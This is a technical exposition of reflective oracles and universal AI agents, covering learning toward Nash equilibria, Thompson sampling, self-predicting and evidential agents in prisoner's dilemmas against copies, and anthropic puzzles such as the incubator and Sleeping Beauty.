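Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any environments besides the estimable ones belong to the reflective class for every choice of oracle. The finite checks used in the search for an oracle suggest that none do. Suppose first that a single machine always gives an answer and produces the same environment μ with every reflective oracle. A program could then estimate μ without an oracle. It would run the machine with all the partial oracles that pass the checks up to level 1, then up to level 2 and so on, until the machine gave nearly the same probabilities with all of them. This would have to happen eventually, because otherwise an infinite path of partial oracles would lead to a reflective oracle with which the machine did not produce μ.

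Different oracles might need different machines to produce μ, but one can deal with the machines one at a time. If μ is not estimable, one can narrow the set of oracles at each stage to those with which the next machine fails to produce μ. An oracle that remains after every stage does not have μ in its class. Proofs of results such as the low basis theorem follow a similar pattern. If the argument is sound, the environments in every reflective oracle's class are exactly the estimable ones. An environment that is non-estimable because it contains copies of reflective AIXI would then be outside the class for some oracles, though always inside it for the oracle that the copies use.

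## What happens when several such agents share an environment?

Agents that consult the same reflective oracle can learn to predict one another. Their behaviour can then be analysed with game theory, whose central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies (called policies in the theory of AIXI) in which no player could gain by changing only their own. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε this way.

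Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player to start with an equilibrium strategy, although game theorists often assume that rational players will play one. If an opponent at rock, paper, scissors has usually chosen rock in similar games, a Bayesian would choose paper, whereas the equilibrium strategy gives each option a probability of 1/3. If Bayesian players reach an equilibrium at all, they have to do so by learning.

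### The grain of truth problem

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to them. If the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually chose, the players come to predict future play accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. It is enough for each player's beliefs to contain a grain of truth, which means they give positive probability to the others' actual strategies.

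The condition is hard to meet because those strategies are themselves best responses to beliefs. Suppose two players have beliefs over the same class of strategies, and each plays a best response to its beliefs. That response may lie outside the class, in which case the other player has given it probability zero. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class that contains the best responses to beliefs over it. A class with only one equilibrium strategy per player contains these best responses, but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive probability.

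Kalai and Lehrer's example of a class that works comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player receives 3 per step if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player 0. The strategy g_t cooperates until step t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The strategy g_∞ never defects first.

A patient player who is sure of facing g₁₀ does best with g₉, which defects one step earlier. After any defection, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best response is to defect too. The best response to any prior is therefore to cooperate up to some step and defect afterwards, which is also a strategy in the class. Two such players either cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever.

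Leike and colleagues point out that this no longer holds if tit-for-tat is added. Tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last action, so it returns to cooperation if the opponent does. Suppose a player believes that the opponent is g₁₀ with probability 0.9 and tit-for-tat with probability 0.1. The table gives the player's rewards from step 9, after eight steps of cooperation.

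| Player's strategy | Steps 9–12 against g₁₀ | Steps 9–12 against tit-for-tat | Each later step against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| g_∞ | 3, 0, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| g₉ | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Defect at step 9, offer peace at step 10 | 5, 0, 1, 1 | 5, 0, 5, 0 | 3 |

The last strategy cooperates at step 10, defects at step 11 while it waits for the reply, and cooperates from step 12 on if the opponent cooperated at step 11. Its expected total over the four steps is 7.3, compared with 5.7 for g_∞ and 8.0 for g₉. It then gains 0.2 per step on g₉, because it can resume cooperation with tit-for-tat, and overtakes g₉ after four more steps. For a patient player, it beats every strategy in the enlarged class, but it is not in that class itself, because no g strategy cooperates after a defection and tit-for-tat never defects first.

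One could add this strategy to the list, but each addition creates a new best response outside it, and this usually goes on without end, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's (2016) announcement of Leike and colleagues' result.

The strategies that a machine can compute with a fixed reflective oracle form a class where this process has already ended. The class contains every estimable strategy, including tit-for-tat and the peace offer. It also has a dominant mixture, which can serve as a player's beliefs about an unknown opponent. A player with these beliefs can choose a best response by querying the oracle about which action is better, so the best response is also in the class.

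### Agents that know each other's strategies

The first result about games, from Fallenstein and colleagues in 2015, concerns agents that know each other's programs and play a game once, without learning. Like reflective AIXI, each agent chooses between two actions by asking the oracle whether a comparison machine outputs the first action with probability above 1/2.

They prove that the agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on these questions. In an equilibrium, a player takes the better of two actions with certainty and may randomise only if both are equally good. For these agents, the reflective conditions impose the same requirement on the oracle's answers.

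In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the choices match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. Let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that the players choose heads. Heads is worth s₂ to the first player and tails is worth 1 − s₂, so the first player's comparison machine outputs heads with probability

½ · (s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1) = s₂

The second player's machine outputs heads with probability 1 − s₁. If s₂ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to make the first player choose heads, so s₁ would be 1. The second player's machine would then output heads with probability 0, so s₂ would have to be 0, a contradiction. If s₂ were below 1/2, s₁ would be 0 and s₂ would have to be 1, again a contradiction. So s₂ is 1/2, and by the same reasoning s₁ is 1/2 as well.

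Each player's program queries the oracle once and acts on the answer. All the randomness in their play comes from the oracle, which has to randomise for the same reason as with the liar machine. Classical game theory includes mixed strategies in the definition of a player, whereas here the players are ordinary programs within a larger program that describes their world.

The connection also runs the other way. For any finite set of machines that only ask about each other, and ask a limited number of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game whose equilibria give the oracle's answers. The liar machine becomes a game with three players:

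- The main player's probability of choosing 1 is the oracle's probability s of returning 1.
- A copy player provides a second, independent choice with the same probability.
- An auxiliary player plays a variant of matching pennies against the copy player, with payoffs that force the copy's probability to equal the main player's.

The main player receives 1/2 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it receives 1 if the copy chooses 0 and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is 1 − s, where s is the probability that the copy chooses 1. The only equilibrium is s = 1/2, and every reflective oracle gives this answer.

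Leike and colleagues extended the result to games of unlimited length, in which players act repeatedly and may observe different things. Each strategy is a program that has access to the other players' programs, works out the environment they create, and queries the oracle for the best action in it. The circularity is again harmless because each program queries the oracle about the others without running them. The resulting strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that they are optimal against each other even after histories that the players never reach. If the game is computable, suitable oracles make these strategies limit-computable.

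### Bayesian agents in a known repeated game

Agents that have to learn each other's strategies are closer to AIXI. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem "immediately" implies convergence for Bayesian agents with a reflective oracle, if the agents know the game and know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, say that the paper did not prove this or explicitly construct the class of strategies that the theorem requires. They did both in 2025, without assuming that the agents know the others are Bayesian.

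In their version, each agent knows its own payoffs, sees every action, and uses the dominant mixture as its beliefs about each opponent. The agents use the oracle to find best responses, so their actual strategies are in the class and the mixture gives them positive weight. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that, for every ε above zero, with probability 1 there is a time after which the agents' play is within ε of the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium. This result covers only the probabilities of what will actually happen, so the agents may remain wrong about how the others would react to moves that nobody makes.

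The agents can reach an equilibrium with random actions, such as fair coin flips in matching pennies, although a Bayesian never needs to randomise. A Bayesian could break ties by a fixed rule, such as always choosing heads, but a machine with a reflective oracle can't in general apply such a rule because it can't always establish that two values are exactly equal. An agent that did apply one might have a strategy outside the class, and its opponents would then lack a grain of truth. The proof therefore depends on the agents leaving ties to the oracle.

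### Why a grain of truth is not enough in an unknown game

Reflective AIXI doesn't know the rules of its environment and may not know that other agents exist. Leike and colleagues show how Bayesian agents can fail in this setting. In their example, two agents play matching pennies without knowing the game, and each sees only its own rewards.

The first agent, which wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails forever. The second always plays heads. The first wins 2/3 of the time and the second 1/3. Both can be acting optimally given their beliefs, even though either could win every round against the other's current play, the first by always playing heads and the second by repeating tails, tails, heads.

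Suppose the second agent gives weight 0.01 to the usual mixture of environments and 0.99 to a hypothesis of permanent punishment. Under this hypothesis, everything happens as the mixture predicts while the agent plays heads, but the first tails brings a reward of 0 forever. As long as the agent plays heads, the mixture and the hypothesis make the same predictions, so no observation can change their weights. The agent expects at most 0.01 per step from playing tails, and it soon learns to expect about 1/3 from heads. If its early expectations are too low to keep it playing heads, giving the mixture an even smaller weight solves the problem. A similar prior keeps the first agent playing its pattern.

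Leike and Hutter call such priors dogmatic. Both agents' priors contain a grain of truth, but neither agent explores enough to correct its beliefs, so their play never approaches an equilibrium.

If the second agent knew it was playing matching pennies, no prior about its opponent could have this effect. It would know that random choices win half the time against any opponent, so it would not settle for 1/3.

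### What Thompson sampling changes

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes an agent explore by acting on one randomly chosen hypothesis at a time. In the version that Leike and colleagues use, the agent repeats three steps:

1. It picks an environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current posterior weights.
2. It follows the optimal policy for that environment until only a small fraction ε_t of the total weight of future rewards remains.
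3. It updates its weights on what it saw and picks again.

If each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the second step lasts 22 time steps for ε_t = 0.1 and 44 for ε_t = 0.01. The fraction ε_t shrinks towards zero over time, so the agent tests each hypothesis for longer. Short tests could miss rewards that come only after many correct actions.

In the example, the second agent would pick an environment from the usual mixture about once in a hundred samples. If the first agent kept repeating heads, heads, tails, the sampled environment would usually include that pattern, and the optimal policy for it would include playing tails. The second agent's first win after playing tails would refute the hypothesis of permanent punishment. A plain Bayesian agent never plays tails, because the expected loss outweighs the same 1% chance that the hypothesis is wrong.

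Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that in every environment in the reflective class, the expected gap between the best achievable value and the agent's value tends to zero. To each agent, the others are part of an environment in this class, so the probability that it plays within ε of a best response tends to 1. Leike and colleagues conclude that if all the agents use Thompson sampling, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε above zero. This holds in any computable game, even if the agents don't know the game or that others are playing it. With a suitable oracle, their strategies are limit-computable.

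The agents must belong to the class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that they do when a machine can estimate the prior weights and the weights sum to one. With Solomonoff weights of 2^−K, an agent that uses Thompson sampling might never finish picking an environment. The machine that completes the mixture doesn't help, because Thompson sampling needs a weight for each individual environment.

The agents may converge to an equilibrium that isn't subgame perfect, because they don't generally learn what would happen after actions they never take. The optimality criterion also compares an agent only with the best it can still achieve. If the punishment in the example were real, a Thompson sampler would eventually trigger it and receive no reward from then on, but it would still count as optimal because no policy could then do better. Thompson samplers may therefore converge to an equilibrium in which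 they have all lost their chance of high reward by exploring.

### The impossibility theorems

Several theorems had suggested that nobody would find a large class with a grain of truth. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, players who optimise with sufficiently diverse beliefs each choose a strategy that the opponent was certain they would not play. Nachbar (2003) generalised this in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*. Wyeth and colleagues state the result as four conditions that no class of strategies can satisfy together:

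- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- Caution and symmetry: simple modifications of a strategy in the class, such as swapping the names of the actions, are also in the class.
- Purity: for some fixed ε, every random strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart, also in the class, that only takes actions to which the random strategy gives probability above ε.
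- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Matching pennies shows how these conditions conflict. Suppose the first player uses a best response from the class. Purity guarantees that this strategy has a deterministic counterpart, and symmetry guarantees that the class also contains a strategy for the second player that always plays the opposite of what the counterpart would play. The first player learns to predict this deterministic opponent and should then match it nearly every time. But the first player's strategy gives probability above ε to the counterpart's action at every step, and that action always loses, so the strategy cannot be close to a best response.

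The reflective class violates purity. Wyeth and colleagues prove this with a strategy that works through a list of all oracle machines. At step t, it queries the oracle on whether the t-th machine would output 1 with probability above 1/2, and does the opposite. If the t-th machine is deterministic, the strategy is certain to take a different action from it. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore takes, at some step, an action to which this strategy gives zero probability. The second player in the matching pennies argument may have no deterministic counterpart to exploit, because no machine can predict the oracle's random answers.

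Dean Foster and Peyton Young described a different obstacle in 2001. They add to each payoff a small random number drawn from a continuous distribution. A rational player randomises only if two actions have exactly equal expected values, which has probability zero after this change. In matching pennies, the players therefore almost surely stop randomising. If they could predict each other, each would exploit the other's next move, but they cannot both succeed at once. Foster and Young conclude that the players almost never learn to predict each other or come close to an equilibrium.

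Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it doesn't allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers. This reply limits the scope of their theorem but doesn't refute Foster and Young. A number drawn from a continuous distribution is almost surely uncomputable, and Wyeth and colleagues' convergence proof covers only computable games, so it doesn't apply to a game with such payoffs.

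Their second reply is that exact ties can occur in the games they do cover because the mixture includes machines that may never produce an output. The oracle's answers determine how these machines are completed, so they can make two expected values exactly equal. Similarly, the environment that outputs the less likely bit forces the prediction to exactly 1/2. In matching pennies, such a tie is part of a consistent set of oracle answers, so it doesn't have to happen by luck.

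### Do all the agents need the same oracle?

All of these convergence results assume that the agents use the same oracle. If they used different oracles, an agent might lack a grain of truth. For instance, an opponent with a different oracle might output solutions to the halting problem through its actions, and an agent with a limit-computable oracle could not learn to predict those actions reliably.

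The oracle also selects the equilibrium. Suppose two agents with different programs meet once in the two-lane corridor, where each receives 1 if they avoid a collision. If they go left with probabilities s₁ and s₂, their comparison machines output left with probabilities 1 − s₂ and 1 − s₁. Three answers are consistent:

| First agent goes left | Second agent goes left | Expected reward for each |
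|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | 1 |
| Never | Always | 1 |
| Half the time | Half the time | 1/2 |

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. The choice of oracle therefore determines who goes left, and the agents don't work it out themselves. If the first agent used an oracle with the first solution and the second agent used one with the second solution, both would go left and collide. Agents that share an oracle can also collide. In the third solution they do so half the time, because the oracle answers each call independently and the agents can't use it as a shared coin flip to coordinate.

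How much this matters depends on the game. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, so if the players know the game and each assumes that the other shares its oracle, each will choose heads half the time even if their oracles differ. Different oracles cause trouble in games such as the corridor, where the agents have a common interest but can serve it in several ways. For learning agents, separate oracles are a problem even when there is only one equilibrium, because each agent's full strategy has to be in the other's class.

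Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption that all agents share the same oracle critical, and find it hard to justify as a description of people. They do see some reason to model human reasoning with reflective oracles. People should treat others as roughly their equals in computing power, and since that power is limited, their reasoning about each other has to stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one model of how it stops, but this doesn't explain why everyone should reach the same answers.

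They suggest a few cases where a shared oracle might be reasonable. One is a single agent that uses the same oracle to predict both itself and its environment. This seems sound, but it doesn't support the theorems about several agents. More speculatively, they mention members of a common culture and the parts of a single mind, which at least partly cooperate. A common culture does settle some questions like the corridor one, such as which side of the road to drive on. But a reflective oracle also has to settle every other question about every machine, including questions about situations that no convention covers.

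Developers could make artificial agents share an oracle by giving them all the same program for finding a limit-computable oracle, with the same search order. The agents' guesses would then converge to the same answers, but agents that stopped searching at different times could still hold different partial oracles.

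## How does the agent treat its own actions and exact copies of itself?

Two copies of reflective AIXI that share an oracle and have the same history choose the same action, except when the oracle randomises. The agent does not use this fact when it decides. It models its copy as part of the environment, which takes the agent's action as an input, so the agent treats its own choice as free and the copy's simultaneous choice as given.

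### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* discusses a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which an agent has proof that its opponent is an exact copy of itself. Each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other player 0.

Let s be the probability that the copy cooperates. For reflective AIXI, cooperating has an expected reward of 2s and defecting has an expected reward of 3s + (1 − s) = 1 + 2s, so defecting is better by 1 whatever s is. Dividing the rewards by 3 to fit the scale from 0 to 1 reduces this difference to 1/3, so the agent's comparison machine outputs "cooperate" with probability ½ · (1 − 1/3) = 1/3. This is below 1/2, so the oracle makes the agent defect. The copy makes the same oracle query and also defects, so each receives 1, although both would have received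 2 by cooperating.

The agent can correctly predict that its copy will defect. But when it compares its two actions, it uses the same probability s that the copy cooperates for both, even though s is also its own probability of cooperating. In a repeated game, but not in a single round, the agent's action could influence the copy's later choices by becoming part of the copy's history, which can make cooperation worthwhile.

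Philosophers disagree about whether defecting is a mistake here. In causal decision theory, an action's value depends on what it causes. The agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, so defecting is better. In evidential decision theory, an action's value depends on what the agent should expect on learning that it has taken the action. An agent that learns it has cooperated should expect that its copy has too, so cooperating is better. A standard objection to evidential decision theory uses a case in which a gene causes both a liking for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The theory can advise against smoking because smoking would be a sign of the gene, even though abstaining doesn't prevent cancer.

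For an evidential agent, let q be the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and r the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent defects. The expected payoff is 2q for cooperating and 1 + 2r for defecting, so the agent cooperates if q − r is greater than 1/2. With a perfect copy, q = 1 and r = 0. For reflective AIXI, q and r are always equal.

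### Self-AIXI predicts its later actions

To use its own action as evidence, an agent needs beliefs about what it will do. AIXI has none, because it plans all its later actions. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), introduced an agent called Self-AIXI that predicts them instead. It has the usual mixture ξ over environments and a second mixture ζ over policies it might be following. The value of taking action a after history h is

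Q(h, a) = expected discounted reward if the agent takes a now, percepts follow ξ, and all later actions follow ζ

Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. Its formula for Q averages over predicted future actions, whereas AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every future step. The history records Self-AIXI's choices, so ζ can learn that the agent keeps picking the action with the highest Q and predict that it will continue to do so. The idea comes from game-playing systems such as MuZero, which train a network to predict the results of their own search. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

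Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI tends to zero under two assumptions, one of which is that ζ's class contains Self-AIXI's own policy. They suggest adding the policy if it is missing, but this changes ζ and so changes the policy Self-AIXI follows. Wyeth and colleagues proved in 2025 that reflective oracles solve this problem. If ζ and ξ are dominant mixtures over the reflective-oracle-computable policies and environments, Self-AIXI's policy is in ζ's class for the same reason that reflective AIXI's is, so ζ learns to predict it.

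The other assumption, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy", concerns the gap between the best possible value and the value of the agent's own policy. On average, the expected gap after the action that would make it largest must be less than 1/γ times the gap after the action the agent actually takes, where γ is the weight of each reward relative to the one before. For γ = 0.9, the factor must be below 1.11. The agent must therefore do almost as well in situations it avoids as in those it enters. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this holds apart from some exotic cases, but Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown it for any combination of policies and environments. Wyeth (2025) writes in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that the condition essentially assumes the conclusion.

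Wyeth illustrates the problem with an example called "sink or swim". An agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose that staying is worth 0.6, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. An agent that plans ahead jumps in, because it will choose to swim. Self-AIXI has to predict what it will do in the water. If it assigns a probability below 0.6 to swimming, it stays on the island and never finds out that it would have swum.

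The example also shows why it matters when ζ is updated. Suppose ζ gives equal weight to two policies. One jumps and then swims. The other stays, and would sink if it were in the water. With these weights, the agent's probability of swimming after a jump is 0.5, so it stays. But jumping would rule out the policy that stays, so the probability of swimming given a jump is 1, and the agent should jump. The explicit formula for Q in Catt and colleagues' paper uses the weights from before the action. Wyeth and colleagues consider this an error because it conflicts with the rest of that paper, and their own definition updates the weights on the action first.

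With this correction, Self-AIXI's action is evidence about its own later behaviour. It is still not evidence about other agents, because the weights in ξ change only with percepts. In the prisoner's dilemma, q therefore equals r, and Self-AIXI defects against its copy.

### AIXI on the joint sequence

A more direct approach is to apply Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It plans like AIXI but takes the probability of each percept e from a mixture over joint hypotheses νᵢ:

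ξ(e | h, a) = Σ wᵢ(h, a) · νᵢ(e | h, a)

The weight wᵢ(h, a) is proportional to the prior weight of νᵢ times the probability νᵢ assigns to the history h followed by the action a. Hypotheses that assign higher probability to the action gain weight relative to the others, so the action can change the agent's beliefs about its environment.

Without a reflective oracle, having to predict its own actions can spoil joint AIXI's reward predictions even in a trivial environment. Suppose the action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. Wyeth and Hutter prove that there is an infinite sequence of actions for which the probability joint AIXI assigns to the resulting rewards tends to zero. Their proof uses the fact that Solomonoff induction can fail to learn that each even-numbered bit in a sequence copies the bit before it. Here the odd-numbered bits are the actions and the even-numbered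 bits are the rewards. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because its mixture takes the actions as given and predicts only the rewards. The joint mixture must predict both, and none of its hypotheses generates these actions.

Rescaling the mixture's probabilities to sum to one lets it learn any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. It is not known whether this also works for random environments, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose a sequence of actions that causes the failure. The proof uses a worst-case sequence, but joint AIXI's own policy is outside its hypothesis class, so the usual guarantees cannot rule such a sequence out.

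A reflective oracle removes this difficulty, because the whole sequence of actions and percepts then comes from a hypothesis with positive weight, so the usual convergence theorems apply to both.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe an alternative without an oracle, which turns each joint hypothesis into an environment before mixing and updates the weights only on percepts. This mixture dominates AIXI's, so it avoids the failure, but the agent's actions no longer count as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

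### Wyeth's evidential agent

Wyeth combines the joint sequence with a reflective oracle and with Self-AIXI's way of choosing. Let ξ now be reflective Solomonoff induction on the sequence of actions and percepts. The value of an action is

Q(h, a) = expected discounted reward under ξ, given the history h and the action a

This expectation covers the agent's later actions as well as its percepts. The designs so far differ in two respects:

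| Agent | Later actions | Own action is evidence about the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | Planned | No |
| Self-AIXI | Predicted | No |
| Joint AIXI | Planned | Yes |
| Wyeth's agent | Predicted | Yes |

Wyeth prefers an agent that predicts its later actions to one that plans them, because an agent may not control all its later actions. His example is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to such a room, each time planning to behave properly once inside. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for proper behaviour but radiation prevents this nine times out of ten, AIXI values entering the room at 1, whereas an agent that predicts its own actions learns to value it at 0.1.

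This creates the problem of sink or swim, which Wyeth proposes to solve with a self-trust assumption. The agent must give a weight of at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis that it is in the true environment, ψ, and that the same decision rule will choose its later actions. Wyeth claimed as a theorem that if ψ is deterministic and δ is small enough, the agent's policy is close to optimal.

Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof assumes that the agent's value estimates are roughly correct even for actions it does not take, but the agent can underestimate those actions. He doubts that the theorem is true as stated, although he thinks special "cooperative" oracles might repair it.

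Sink or swim shows how self-trust can fail to help. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.999 to the hypothesis that it follows its own decision rule, and this rule makes it stay on the island. In nearly all the remaining hypotheses, it jumps and drowns. To evaluate jumping, the agent has to set aside the favoured hypothesis, since it doesn't jump under that hypothesis. Most of the remaining weight is on hypotheses in which it drowns, so it stays. Its trust in its own decision rule is justified, yet it receives 0.6 when it could have had 1. The same reasoning works however small δ is, which supports Wyeth's doubts.

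The agent can always calculate the value of an action, because ξ never gives any finite history a probability of exactly zero. But the value of an action it is almost certain not to take depends on hypotheses it has almost ruled out. Wyeth regards this as an open problem. It arises, for instance, when an agent reads its own source code and becomes nearly certain of its next decision. He also expects learning from one's own actions to affect games against copies, but had not studied such games.

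Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle, using one joint mixture instead of Self-AIXI's two separate ones makes little difference to prediction. Each mixture dominates the other, so their total log losses differ by at most a fixed number of bits. This bound applies to the history that actually occurs. The two approaches may make very different predictions about what follows an action the agent never takes, so the agents may still choose differently.

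### Beliefs about whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025 by a team mostly at Google, develops the joint approach into a theory of several agents. Its hypotheses, called universes, give the probabilities of the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and may contain other agents. The agent has a mixture ρ over universes and updates it after every action and percept.

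The theory covers agents that plan and agents that predict themselves. An agent of the first kind acts optimally for the percept probabilities ρ(e | h, a), as joint AIXI does. An agent of the second kind looks only k steps ahead and leaves the rest to its predictions about itself. For k = 1, the value of an action is

Q₁(h, a) = expected value, under ρ(e | h, a), of (1 − γ) · r + γ · V(h, a, e)

where r is the reward in the percept e and V is the value that ρ predicts for the agent's own future behaviour. This is the same rule as Wyeth's. For larger k, the agent replaces V with the value of the best next action according to the same formula with k − 1. Under additional assumptions, these agents converge to full planning. The self-model learns to predict choices that look k steps ahead, so planning another k steps on top of it has the effect of looking 2k steps ahead, and so on.

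For the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the agent gives weight w to universes in which its opponent is a copy. In half of these both players cooperate, and in the other half both defect, because the agent doesn't yet know what its program will do. In the remaining universes, each player chooses independently with a fair coin. Then

q = (1 + w)/2 and r = (1 − w)/2

so q − r = w, and the agent cooperates if w is above 1/2. With w = 0.8, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

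The agent's action is informative about its copy's action here because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in. If it were certain of one universe in which it and its copy each choose at random through separate calls to the oracle, it would learn nothing about the copy's choice from its own, and it would defect.

The paper measures how much an agent's policy π reveals about its environment ν by the quantity

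S = log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

where w(π, ν) is the prior weight of the universe that combines them. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe a policy and 1,050 bits to describe an environment that contains a copy of it. Separately, they take 2,050 bits. Together they might take only 1,060, because one can write the shared program once and use it twice. With the corresponding prior weights, S is about 990 bits. The paper proves that under a Solomonoff prior the average of S is always positive. An agent that favours simple universes therefore expects some similarity between itself and its surroundings, without anyone building this in.

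In the same example, the upper bound on the agent's total prediction loss falls from 2,050 bits to 1,060. These are only bounds, so the true losses may differ by less, and the paper mentions priors for which S is very large in some universes but the predictions are no better. Taking similarity into account never makes predictions worse on average when the universes are weighted by the agent's own prior.

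If S is zero for every universe, an agent that plans with these beliefs is equivalent to an ordinary Bayesian agent with separate beliefs about its environment, and it defects against its copy. A positive average does not guarantee cooperation, which requires q − r to exceed 1/2 in the situation at hand. S can also be large without favouring cooperation, for example if the prior links the agent's cooperation to the other player's defection.

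### Does the theory predict cooperation?

The convergence theorems require ρ to give positive weight to the true universe, including the agent's own policy. A reflective oracle is one way to meet this requirement. The paper's alternative is the Reflective Universal Inductor, which lets machines query the predictions of the universal mixture over those same machines. This is circular in much the same way as a reflective oracle, and the paper proves that a consistent predictor of this kind exists.

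Agents with such beliefs learn to predict themselves and each other. The paper proves that, in repeated games, they converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how the others' actions are linked to its own. Under further conditions, they converge to an "embedded equilibrium", in which the agents agree on these links. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, an embedded equilibrium allows copies to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

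These theorems allow cooperation but don't guarantee it. Suppose an agent has come to give weight 0.96 to universes in which both players cooperate, and 0.04 to universes in which it defects. If the copy also defects in three quarters of the latter, r is 0.25 and q − r is 0.75, so the agent keeps cooperating. If the copy defects in only one quarter of them, r is 0.75 and q − r is 0.25, so the agent should defect. As long as the agent cooperates, it cannot learn from its observations which of these beliefs is right, so its choice depends on its prior, as it does for a Bayesian agent whose dogmatic prior keeps it from exploring.

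The paper chooses the evidential approach because it allows new forms of cooperation and because it matches current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support causal interventions. These are good reasons to study evidential agents, but they do not answer the objection about the smoking gene. Functional decision theory is a rival approach in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its decision procedure. The paper leaves it out because it is hard to formalise for sequences of decisions.

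### Which copy is the agent?

If a world contains several copies of an agent with the same history, the agent cannot tell which copy it is. Reflective AIXI has to form beliefs about this, because its next percept may depend on which one it is. Its hypotheses are machines that output its own percepts, so a machine that simulates the whole world must also specify whose percepts to output. The extra bits this takes lower the weight of the hypothesis.

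The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "incubator" thought experiment shows the effect. A machine tosses a fair coin. On tails, it creates one man with a black beard. On heads, it creates two men in separate dark rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Suppose it takes n bits to describe the set-up, one more to give the result of the toss, and another to specify one of the two men.

| Hypothesis | Bits | Probability |
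|---|---|---|
| Tails, black beard | n + 1 | 1/2 |
| Heads, black beard | n + 2 | 1/4 |
| Heads, white beard | n + 2 | 1/4 |

In the dark, the agent assigns tails a probability of 1/2. If the light goes on and the agent sees a black beard, this rises to 2/3. These probabilities match the self-sampling assumption, which divides a world's probability among the observers in it. The rival self-indication assumption multiplies a world's probability by the number of observers, which gives 1/3 in the dark and 1/2 after the agent sees the beard.

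This agreement depends on both men being equally easy to specify. Suppose the shortest program outputs the percepts of the man with the black beard by default, and needs five extra bits to switch to the other man. The three hypotheses then have probabilities of about 0.49, 0.49 and 0.015. The agent still assigns tails a probability of 0.49 in the dark, but only 1/2 after seeing a black beard.

With many copies, the differences can be much larger. Among about a million copies that each take 20 bits to point to, an additional one that takes only 5 bits has a probability of about 3% rather than one in a million. Nobody knows what the shortest programs for a realistic world look like, and a different universal computer could change all these bit counts. The general claim that reflective AIXI follows the self-sampling assumption is therefore no more reliable than the guess about how many bits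 it takes to point to each copy.

The agent's own choice can also affect how likely it is to be a copy. Suppose it faces a button that pays 1 when pressed. If the agent is the original, pressing the button also costs it 10 and creates about a million copies with the same memories, each facing its own button. A copy's button pays 1 and has no other effect. Pressing is worthwhile if the probability of being a copy is above 0.9.

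Suppose it takes 16 more bits to point to a copy than to the original. If the original presses the button, the 2^20 copies together have 2^20 · 2^−16 = 16 times the original's weight. The agent then has a 16/17 probability (about 0.94) of being a copy, so it should press. If the original doesn't press, copies exist only in worlds where something overrides its decision. Describing such an intervention might take another 20 bits, which makes the probability of being a copy negligible, so the agent should not press. Both solutions are consistent, and the choice of reflective oracle determines which one occurs. The agent cannot choose between them, because it treats its own action as free while the original's action is already built into the hypotheses.

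This can even lead to a certain loss. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an experimenter tosses a fair coin on Sunday and wakes the agent on Monday. If the coin landed tails, the experimenter also erases its memory of Monday and wakes it again on Tuesday. Reflective AIXI always has its full history, so one has to model the erasure by replacing it with a new copy that has only the old memories, and by counting the rewards of both awakenings for each. Someone offers the agent a bet on Sunday, before the toss, and another bet at each awakening:

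| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −13 | +16 |
| Monday | +11 | −9 |
| Tuesday | none | −9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |
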